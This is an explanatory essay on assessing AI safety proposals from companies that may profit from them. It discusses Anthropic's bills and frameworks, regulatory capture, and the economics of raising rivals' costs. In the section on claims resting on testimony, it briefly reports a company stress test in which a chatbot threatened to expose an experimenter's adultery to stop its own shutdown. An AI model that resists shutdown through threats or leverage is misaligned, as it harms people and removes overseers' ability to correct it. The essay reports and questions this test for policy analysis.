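# Motives and effects in judging AI safety proposals: how to assess a rule that may benefit its proposer

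## The dispute over safety rules proposed by companies that may profit from them

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems ask governments for regulation. They say the technology is dangerous enough to need outside testing, published safety plans or slower development, and the rules they propose would bind both them and their competitors. Critics answer that the warnings are a pretext for gaining a commercial advantage, since a large company can afford to follow a rule that would ruin a small one. The dispute is about how to judge a safety rule when its proposer (the person or organisation that puts it forward or campaigns for it) may profit from it.

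The dispute took its present form in an exchange in October 2025. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models) and heads its policy work, published a speech in *Import AI 431* (2025) in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid" of it. His reasons were that developers grow these systems rather than design them, that the systems develop complicated goals which may not match what people want, and that they already write some of the code used to build their successors. His request was fairly modest. He urged the public to force companies like his own to release data on employment, mental health, child safety, and AI systems that depart from their makers' intentions. He also observed that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", which could be read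 as a forecast or, less charitably, as a plan.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI "czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

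The quarrel was rooted in a fight over state legislation, which Axios described in *New AI battle*. The White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed a major AI bill in California, SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended that choice in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that the bill exempts any company with yearly revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". The exemption is the better of his two arguments because anyone can read it in the bill, while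 the argument about customers doesn't cover start-ups that hope to replace Claude rather than buy it.

Vice President JD Vance voiced the suspicion before Sacks did. In Paris in February 2025, he suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors, as Platformer recalled in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

In 2026 the charge spread to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. When Amodei wrote in June that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous models, Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. Accusations followed from both the American right and left. Eric Miller, a policy adviser on the right, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that testing and compliance rules become barriers to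 entry when a ten-person start-up has to meet them. The New Republic, on the left, compared the companies' policy plans with the climate pledges of oil producers, and described Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as having "a financial interest in a regulatory regime that preserves their business model". In August Sacks and Amodei argued again over who gains from regulation, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026).

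By September both chief executives were calling for the leading companies to slow down together. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit output, so the companies wanted the government to permit the talks. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, told them to slow down if they wished but to stop pretending that the law needed suspending "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). The columnist Erick Erickson made a similar charge in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which he says Claude wrote with only a few edits from him. The column is therefore poor evidence that the charge is true, though it is good evidence that people were making it.

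Writers who want more regulation than Sacks does were no less critical. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought President Trump foolish for wanting no regulation but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. When Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October, the technology critic Brian Merchant, in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused it of trying "to write its own laws". The following month, OpenAI raised the same problem in a new form by proposing that the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

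### Four questions in one accusation

Sacks's original post packs several claims into very few words. "Fear-mongering" implies that Anthropic does not believe its warnings, or at least inflates them. "Strategy" implies a commercial reason for issuing them, and "capture" implies that the company will come out ahead. The complaint about start-ups concerns the effect on other people. Someone could accept any one of these claims and deny the rest, so it helps to pull them apart:

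1. Does the proposer believe what it says? The answer is a judgement of its sincerity.
2. What incentives does it have? An incentive is a gain or loss that gives someone a reason to act. Outsiders can see it from the proposer's position, without reading anyone's mind.
3. What would it gain? Its private benefit includes money, market position and reputation, whether or not it sought them.
4. What would the rule do to everyone else? The public effect covers safety, and also prices, choice and innovation.

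Incentives and private benefit are easy to confuse. Incentives exist before the rule does, and they can conflict. A company about to sell shares to the public has reason both to look careful and to avoid frightening investors. Private benefit is what the company would actually gain from the rule, and the company can misjudge it. A company can also benefit without hurting its rivals. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), ABC News reported the view of Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, that Silicon Valley is more comfortable talking about unproven threats than about surveillance or AI in warfare. If she is right, the companies gain from warning about such threats even if no rule follows.

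In much of the published argument, people think they are contradicting each other when they are answering different questions. Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, drew on years of weighing corporate claims to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", which is a judgment about what they believe. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees are worried but still called the company's mission hypocritical because it benefits from framing safety as a problem. The New Republic allowed that Amodei may believe his frightening stories, insisted that he has a financial interest, and concluded that the companies' products should face stringent regulation anyway. Miller, who opposes the rules, made his case "regardless of Amodei's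 specific motivations". Those two articles disagree about regulation, but neither bases its conclusion on whether Amodei is sincere.

The Economic Security Project, in *In the Media*, separated the question of motive from the question of effect most clearly. Altman had called for an American-led international body to set standards for testing AI. The organisation conceded that "the CEO proposing the referee also owns a team", but said the instinct was right because such a body could make policy more impartial. Whether or not that prediction is sound, it concerns what the body would do.

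The charge of hypocrisy, by contrast, draws attention away from a rule's effects. Axios raised it about both sides in 2025: Sacks and others on the White House team came from wealthy technology circles, and Anthropic was professing fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. Hypocrisy on either side would reveal something about the speaker, but it would not change how SB 53 affects Californians.

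An invented case shows how much the four answers can differ. Suppose that Northgate, a company that trains AI models, campaigns for a law requiring every new model to pass a $20 million outside test before release. Its founder sincerely believes that the test will catch models able to help a terrorist make poison. Its investors expect the fee to drive out smaller competitors, so they press the founder to keep campaigning. The law passes. The smaller competitors stop training models and build their products on another company's tested model, so they pay no fees, while Northgate releases eight models a year and pays $160 million. The test turns out to cover only poisons that any chemistry library describes. The queue for testing also delays security repairs by months, and criminals break into hospitals that are waiting for those repairs. Northgate was sincere and had a commercial incentive,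 but it lost money and left the public worse off.

Suppose instead that the founder privately thinks the danger is nonsense and only wants to hurt competitors, which the fee does. But the test works, and in its second year it stops a model that would have given usable instructions for a new poison. The founder is richer, and the public pays higher prices but is safer. Nobody could have predicted either result by studying the founder.

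### Regulatory capture

Sacks's accusation centres on regulatory capture, which means the steering of rules or regulators towards an industry's interest and away from the public's. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation, and that any industry with enough political power will use the state to keep newcomers out. The usual example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business for forty years and never admitted a new major long-distance airline (then called a trunk carrier).

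Companies can shape rules in their favour without bribery. A company with a lot at stake in a rule will spend heavily to shape it, while each member of the public has too little at stake to bother. In technical fields, the regulator also has to hire people who understand the industry, and most of them have worked in it. Sacks made a related complaint in September 2026 when, as Constantin noted, he questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

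Capture does happen, but it is harder to show that it has happened in a given case, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that people make the charge too easily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and the historian David Moss say that an accuser needs some account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intended that shift and acted to cause it. Showing that a rule matches an industry's wishes falls well short of this, because companies and the public sometimes want the same thing.

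Carpenter had given a more surprising reason for caution in an earlier paper, *Protection without Capture* (2004). He built a mathematical model of an agency, such as a drug regulator, that learns about the products it approves and worries about its public standing. In the model, early entrants wait less for approval than later ones, and companies that submit many products can do better than those that submit few. The agency favours established firms because it is cautious and uncertain about what it is approving, not because they have captured it, though an observer would suspect capture. An AI regulator might well show the same pattern.

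Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, industry influence has made the rule worse than it could have been, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Proof of weak capture is therefore a reason to repair a rule, but not enough to justify scrapping it.

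Anyone who calls a rule regulatory capture must first show that it serves the public badly, because the accusation itself does not prove this.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's account describes companies pursuing their interests through the state, but leaves out people who support the same rules on principle. The economist Bruce Yandle included them in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, named after two groups that benefited from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did better business when the legal shops closed. The Baptists argued for the laws in public and monitored their enforcement, and politicians could please both groups while talking only about morals.

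The bootleggers profited from the ban on Sunday sales even though the Baptists were sincere, and their profits did not show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. A surtax on Sunday sales might have cut drinking by as much as a ban while raising public revenue, but a coalition whose partners are both content with the ban has little reason to look for an alternative. Economists widely use the idea to describe alliances, though nobody has systematically confirmed it as a general law of politics.

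The investor Marc Andreessen applied Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. The bootleggers in his account were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from competition. The comparison is loose, because Yandle's bootleggers kept quiet and left the moral argument to the Baptists. Anthropic sells AI and also argues publicly for safety rules, so it may be playing both parts. Andreessen's own firm invests in start-ups that such regulation could burden, so his incentive is as visible as that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

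### Suspicion and its limits

Adam Smith gave the classic advice on how to receive such proposals in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He observed that merchants and manufacturers always have an interest in narrowing the competition, which is against the public's interest. A law that comes from them, he wrote, "ought always to be listened to with great precaution", and legislators should adopt it only after examining it at length "with the most suspicious attention". Smith wanted legislators to hear such proposals and examine them slowly, though people often quote him as a reason to reject them. He also noticed that honesty is no safeguard, since merchants had often persuaded country gentlemen to give up both their own interest and the public's, and the gentlemen had agreed out of "a very simple but honest conviction". The same care makes sense towards people who profit from the absence of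 laws, though Smith was writing about people who ask for them.

People can mistakenly reject a good rule because its author profits from it, or accept a bad one because its author means well. Sacks's critics see the first error in him, and he might fairly see the second in anyone who treats Albergotti's verdict on Clark and Amodei as an endorsement of their policies. Both errors come from judging a rule's effect on the public by a fact about its proposer. The first may leave a real danger without a remedy, and the second may give a few companies control of a market without making anyone safer.

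Motives do matter, though, when the case for a rule depends on facts that only the proposer can see, such as the results of a company's private tests, or on a promise about how the proposer will behave later, because the case then depends a good deal on whether the proposer is telling the truth.

A procedure for judging a safety rule that may benefit its proposer starts with the rule and then considers the proposer. The first step is to state the proposal and what would happen without it, identify who gains and who loses, and estimate the effect on safety. The next is to decide how far to trust the proposer's claims wherever the case depends on them, and to judge the proposer's sincerity only by conduct. The last is to test whether another design would give about the same safety with less harm to competition.

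## Stating the proposal, its alternative and the claims that need trust

The first step is to write the proposal down as a rule that states who must do what, above which threshold, and who enforces it, because a slogan is too vague to assess. Anthropic's federal proposals of 2026 make a good exercise because each version was more detailed than the last. The company published an essay and a policy framework in June and had a draft bill circulating in Congress by October.

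Amodei's essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was the least specific. In it, he asked for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outsiders would test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of the AI system, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks.

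Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) supplies much of the remaining detail. The duties would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. To count as one, a company would have to train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would be required to test for the four risks, publish a safety framework, issue a risk report at least every six months, report critical incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator. A government agency, which the framework does not name, could seek penalties from companies that did not comply.

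Once the rule is in this form, anyone can work out which companies are exempt. A company that earns $400 million from AI and spends $900 million on research would be exempt, however dangerous its model.

In its framework, Anthropic wrote that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous models, but it did not settle on one. It offered a range of options that policymakers could mix and match. Under one option the agency could order a model off the market, and under another it would have to sue. A reader in June could therefore judge the testing duties but not how hard it would be to stop a model.

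OpenAI's blueprint, from eight days earlier, left more details unspecified. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that most of what OpenAI's scheme needed to work did not exist yet, including the definitions of its thresholds and the institutions that would assess the models, and that the company was leaving policymakers to build much of it. It was clear that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release. The entry for the rest is "cannot yet judge", because a supporter or critic who fills in the missing details with hopes or fears is judging a rule that nobody has proposed.

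### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

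Even then the Commerce Department, the agency in charge, would have to petition a federal court and make the case itself. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge who had heard evidence of an imminent catastrophe would presumably consider that harm anyway, but only the developer's lawyers could cite a line in the statute to support their argument about harm.

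The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves as fit for the work. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department would have no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

The draft would also preempt, or override, some state laws. It would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

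Advocates of AI safety attacked the draft at once. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered them in a post, which *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces with objections. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language because policymakers had wanted to see it in that form. He said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's capacity to shut down a model. He defended the use of courts as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, but granted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses that power. He said the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to look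 at them again.

In December, Amodei acknowledged mistakes. He said he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

### Stricter or weaker than what?

The second step is to choose the baseline, which is what would happen without the proposal. Two people can agree about every clause of Anthropic's draft and still disagree about whether it would make anyone safer, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

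The draft is plainly stricter than having no law. It would require developers to let outsiders examine their models, require those outsiders to report an imminent danger, and let the government seek a court order. But almost any safety rule would look good in that comparison, and the United States already had some controls on AI in 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria" and that three states had passed frontier safety laws. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare recounted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

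Mowshowitz therefore argued that the government could already take a model down first and argue about it later. He thought it had used this power in a terrible, improvised way, and he wanted a formal version that companies could quickly challenge in court. Compared with that practice, a bill that makes the government go to court first could be a step backwards for safety. The size of that step is unsettled, because the draft bars other agencies and officials from suspending a model, yet Cimino said that the new power would not replace export controls or the government's national security authorities. If he is right, the government could still repeat what it did in June. Someone who fears arbitrary government may reasonably welcome the loss of such a power, but an assessment of the bill should still take that loss into account.

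Existing state law is a harder comparison. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, similarly found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Compared with these statutes, the draft would add a nationwide duty of outside evaluation and a federal route to a blocking order, but it would remove the state rules and whatever state courts could have done. Calvin thought the draft was worse on the point that matters most to him, since it "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting a model.

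A bill before the Massachusetts senate would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. A federal law that overrides state laws also blocks future ones, so the fair comparison is with state law as it would probably develop while the federal law is in force. Hashim believed that stronger state laws were imminent. The record CSIS compiled gives some reason to doubt this, though most of it predates the summer 2026 incidents that alarmed the public.

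Opponents of regulation make the same point about baselines when it suits their case. When Amodei opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, he asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* quoted Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who replied that the real debate was between a light federal rule and intrusive state regimes with audits, liability and even criminal penalties, not "transparency vs. nothing". Chilson wanted less regulation than Calvin does, but he was right to ask what the states would do otherwise.

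The main rival bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Anthropic's draft is weaker in several respects, though both bills use the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion, to define the size of disaster that counts (PolicyRisk, *FRONTIER Act*). The FRONTIER Act differs by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model in an emergency without first persuading a judge. It would also require the largest developers to hire federally licensed evaluators, and let the department write rules and adjust the thresholds as the technology changed (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The two bills are fairly close on state law, since the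 FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on frontier AI. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft much the weaker bill, but still preferred its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

The FRONTIER Act is only a possible outcome without Anthropic's draft, so the baseline should count it in proportion to its chance of passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed it as pending in a House committee, where most bills get no further. Suppose, on an invented scale of safety, that present arrangements score 0, Anthropic's draft 4 and the FRONTIER Act 10, and that Congress will pass only one of the two bills. If the FRONTIER Act would pass with probability p without the draft, the baseline is worth 10p, and the draft beats it only if p is below 0.4. In general, the break-even probability is (D − S) / (R − S), where D is the value of the draft, R that of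 the rival and S that of present arrangements.

The formula separates two disagreements that critics of the draft tended to treat as one, though it doesn't supply the numbers. Hashim worried that the draft could forestall stronger regulation. This concerns p, since he thought the political climate had made a strong law more likely. Calvin's worry concerns D. If the draft is worse than present arrangements, D is below S, and the draft does harm even if the FRONTIER Act has no chance of passing.

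### Three kinds of claim

With the rule and its alternative written down, the third step is to sort the proposer's claims by how much trust they require.

Anyone can check some of these claims. Cimino's statement that the harm thresholds came from California law can be checked against the public texts. Anthropic's first statement about the draft can also be checked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the June framework. That is partly true, since the framework included court enforcement among its options. But in June Anthropic had also recommended that the government publish standards for evaluators and explore licensing them, and had warned that companies might shop for the most lenient evaluator. It had asked Congress not to override state law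 without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. The draft included neither standards nor licensing, but still overrode state law. Readers can confirm this by comparing the two documents, whatever they think Anthropic wanted.

Other claims rest on the proposer's testimony. Amodei wrote that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks his company had found in its Mythos Preview model, and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". Much of the evidence for such forecasts comes from tests inside AI companies. Reason described an earlier stress test at Anthropic in which a chatbot threatened to expose an experimenter's adultery unless he dropped his plan to shut it down. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the test "very contrived". Until outsiders can run such tests themselves, they have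 to decide whose description to trust.

Testimony can support a lenient rule as well as a strict one. Amodei argued that a rigid list of requirements would probably waste most of a company's compliance effort on things that matter little, and said that Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policies. That may be true, but the evidence is the company's own experience, and the conclusion is convenient for a company that would have to comply.

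The remaining claims concern things that the proposer will decide later. Under the draft, a developer would choose and pay its evaluator after the law had passed. Under the June framework, it would write its own safety framework, set the process for changing it, and remove trade secrets from the reports it publishes. Anyone who says such a system will work is predicting how the company will behave when, for example, a stricter evaluator would delay a profitable release. Nobody can check that prediction by reading the bill. Mowshowitz added that the evaluator a company picks would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it, which makes this choice more important than it looks. Cimino's promise to revise the wording on state law also had to be taken on trust until there was a new text to read.

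In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguished statements that only specialists can assess from statements that laypeople can assess too, and pointed out that time may turn the first kind into the second. Only an astronomer can predict the date of an eclipse in the next century, but anyone in the right place on that day can see it. Similarly, when a company releases its test materials, other people can check claims they would otherwise have to take on trust. Whether a company releases them when it could is also informative.

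### When motive counts as evidence

A proposer's motive is irrelevant to claims that anyone can check. It matters somewhat for testimony, and most where the proposer keeps discretion. Philosophers have argued for each of these points.

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis named a version of it "Bulverism" in an essay of the 1940s. His imaginary hero, Ezekiel Bulver, hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answer that he only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that you don't need to refute an opponent if you can explain his error. Lewis replied that you have to show that someone is wrong before you explain why. In his example, a man says he has a large bank balance, and you can't find out whether this is wishful thinking by studying his psychology. You have to go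 through the accounts first, and if the sum is wrong, you can then ask why he made the mistake.

Critics have used Anthropic's self-interest to explain both why it asks for too much regulation and why it asks for too little. In 2025 Sacks attributed the company's calls for regulation to commercial strategy. A year later Hashim thought that its draft bill read as if business interests had won out over safety, and quoted Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic feared government enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against everyone. Because self-interest could explain either kind of bill, readers can't use it to determine which kind this one is. Hashim did at least follow Lewis's order by comparing the texts before offering his explanation, so his comparison would still stand if the explanation were mistaken.

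An ad hominem attacks the arguer rather than the argument. Textbooks usually call it circumstantial when it points to the arguer's situation or interests. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), Douglas Walton used "circumstantial" more narrowly, for the charge that a person's conduct contradicts what they argue. An example is the charge that Anthropic is hypocritical to build what it says it fears. Walton classed the charge that someone stands to gain separately, as bias. He did not think either charge was always a fallacy. When an argument depends on the speaker's credibility, as a witness's evidence does, a critic can fairly cite bias as a reason to give it less weight. It is a fallacy, however, to treat bias as a refutation of the argument.

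Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, explained in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) why a speaker's standing matters less as the argument becomes easier to inspect. In his account, the truth of a claim makes good arguments for it available, and those arguments lead experts to believe it. An expert's belief is evidence of the truth only because it indicates that good arguments exist, so it adds no further evidence for someone who has examined the arguments. In symbols, P(T | A, E) = P(T | A), where T is the truth of the claim, A the quality of the argument and E the expert's belief. Yudkowsky was writing about authority, but the same reasoning applies to self-interest. If a reader has verified that the harm thresholds match California's, Anthropic's profit from them is no reason to doubt the match.

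The equation holds only if the reader has examined the whole argument. Yudkowsky conceded that this rarely happens, because a good authority may know of counter-evidence that the reader has never seen. A proposer who stands to benefit may also know of such evidence, and has a reason to leave it out. So even when every stated claim is true, the proposer's interest can help the reader find where something may be missing. Calvin's point about the court identified such an omission, a harm missing from the draft's list even though every harm listed was real.

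Goldman gave a clear account of how an expert's interests should affect trust in their testimony. He asked how a layperson can choose between two experts when unable to follow their reasoning, and listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert presents, the agreement of other experts, credentials, track records, and signs of interest or bias. To illustrate the last, he cited a study of economic analyses of cancer drugs, in which 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 38 per cent of those with non-profit funding. Goldman thought a layperson is justified in trusting one expert more if there is good evidence that the other is biased, no such evidence about the first, and nothing else to choose by.

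Disputes about AI rules seldom meet those strict conditions. The investors and start-ups who contradict Anthropic also have money at stake, so comparing the two sides' interests may give no reason to prefer either. Goldman also saw that a bias shared by a whole field is very hard for an outsider to detect. If all the leading developers exaggerated what their models can do, their agreement would look like confirmation. How far to discount an interested witness depends partly on arithmetic that comes later in the procedure.

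The case of discretion depends on an old argument about ethics. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that the motive of an action has nothing to do with its morality, "though much with the worth of the agent". In his example, a man who saves someone from drowning does right whether he acts from duty or in hope of a reward. Mill's argument is the strongest philosophical support for judging a rule by its effects.

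But motive helps predict what a person will do next. A rescuer who wants a reward does as much good as one who acts from duty if both save their swimmers, but a town hiring a lifeguard has good reason to care which of them it gets. Mill allowed for this in a footnote to a later edition, where he wrote that motive makes a great difference to our estimate of a person, especially when it indicates a settled disposition that is likely to lead to useful or harmful actions.

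Mill and his critics are therefore talking about different parts of a bill. The duty to report an imminent risk within 72 hours is like the rescue, because the statute fixes it and it binds greedy and conscientious companies alike. The choice of evaluator is more like the lifeguard's summer, because the company will make it repeatedly, mostly out of sight, and often when the careful choice costs money.

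## Working out who gains and who pays

The fourth step is to work out who would gain from the rule and who would pay for it. A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Amodei has defended Anthropic's proposals by pointing out that they would burden his own company, which is relevant but doesn't rule out a net gain for Anthropic.

In Pennington, an American antitrust case of the 1960s, a large coal producer was accused of inducing the miners' union to push up wages across the industry. The large producers had to pay the higher wages too, but they relied more on machinery, so the increase hurt them less than their smaller competitors, which relied more on labour.

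### Raising rivals' costs

Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for gaining an advantage by making competitors' business more expensive rather than improving one's own. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, built a general model with one large company and many small competitors, each too small to influence the price. When a regulation or a wage agreement raises the competitors' costs, they produce less and the price goes up. The large company can profit without first losing money, as it would in a price war, and it can do so even if no competitor closes.

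Let p be the market price, x the number of units the large company sells, and AC its average cost per unit. Its profit is

π = (p − AC)x

Suppose a rule raises the price by Δp and the company's average cost by ΔAC, and the company goes on selling x units. Its profit becomes (p + Δp − AC − ΔAC)x. Subtracting the old profit from the new one gives

Δπ = (Δp − ΔAC)x

so the company gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. It might gain still more by changing how much it sells, so the condition is sufficient for a gain but not strictly necessary.

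The size of the price rise depends on competitors and customers. If the rule adds ΔMC to the cost of each extra unit that competitors make, and the large company keeps its output fixed, then

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)η))

Here σ is the large company's share of the market. When the price rises by 1 per cent, customers cut their purchases by ε per cent, and competitors whose costs haven't changed expand their output by η per cent. With σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and η = 2, the price rises by half of the competitors' extra cost. A rule that added $2 to their cost per unit would raise the price by $1, and the large company would gain if its own average cost rose by less than $1. If customers can easily do without the product, ε is larger and the price rises less.

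The large company's own cost may be tiny. Salop and Scheffman noted that a compulsory product standard could exclude competitors while being "virtually costless" to the company behind it. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise what it already did, so by its own account ΔAC was close to zero. In the same endorsement, Anthropic argued that without the law developers would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that the bill would create "a level playing field". This is a reasonable argument for the law, but it also describes a private benefit, since a company that already pays for safety work gains when its competitors have to pay too.

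Salop and Scheffman showed that a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can still increase the whole industry's profits if newcomers can't enter. This happens when the cost of an extra unit rises by more than average cost does and customers have few alternatives. So a proposer who says "the rule binds us too" has not yet shown that it would lose anything.

The theory doesn't prove the critics' case either. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) uses a fuller version of the model and finds that price, competitors' output and economic welfare could each rise or fall. An antitrust test published by the Cato Institute requires that the conduct both raise rivals' costs and give the company power over price. A company that has ruined one competitor but still faces four strong ones will struggle to charge more. The model also doesn't put a value on accidents prevented, so a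 rule that harms competition may still be worth having for its safety.

### A fixed cost and an exemption

Many safety duties impose a fixed cost, such as a testing team that a company needs no matter how much it sells. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of producing one more unit, so it raises the price only if it drives competitors out or keeps new ones away. Small companies are the most likely to leave because the same sum takes a larger share of their income.

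Suppose that a rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year, and that the market consists of two companies that both charge $10 a unit. The large one earns $20 billion from 2 billion units, so the rule costs it 0.1 per cent of revenue, or one cent a unit. The small one earns $100 million from 10 million units, so the rule costs it 20 per cent of revenue, or $2 a unit, and it closes. The market loses about half of one per cent of its supply. If customers cut their purchases by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, the price rises by about five cents. The large company then earns about five cents more on each unit and pays one cent for the rule, which makes it about $80 million a year better off.

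The example holds only if nobody replaces the lost supply. If three other large developers could serve the small company's customers at the old price, the price would stay at $10. The large company would then be $20 million poorer, less any profit from customers it picked up.

If the rule exempts companies earning less than $500 million, the small company pays nothing and stays open, so the price doesn't rise and the large company loses $20 million. But a medium-sized competitor earning $600 million pays 3.3 per cent of its revenue, which is 33 times the large company's rate.

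It also gives growing companies a reason to hesitate before crossing the threshold. If a company keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit before compliance costs, it makes almost $100 million a year just below the threshold. Above it, the company needs $600 million in revenue to make $100 million. Some owners might prefer to sell to a larger competitor.

Revenue is an imperfect guide to what a company can afford. A $20 million bill would hurt but not ruin a start-up that has $100 million in revenue and $1 billion from investors to spend on training models.

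### A checklist for the other gains

Compliance costs are only one source of advantage. The *Competition Assessment Toolkit* (2017), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), helps officials find others. It sorts restrictions into four groups: those that affect who can start or expand a business, what companies can do to compete, how much incentive they have to compete, and how much choice or information customers have. Officials can use it without knowing who proposed the rule. They begin with a quick check and make a full assessment only if the check raises significant concerns.

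Entry depends partly on the metric that triggers the duties. SB 53 counts all the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, while Anthropic's June 2026 framework counts only revenue from AI or, alternatively, spending on AI research. A small laboratory owned by a large retailer could be above SB 53's revenue threshold and below both of Anthropic's. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warned that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. He also noted that many existing thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, although these were plainly at the frontier. He proposed regulating companies rather than individual models.

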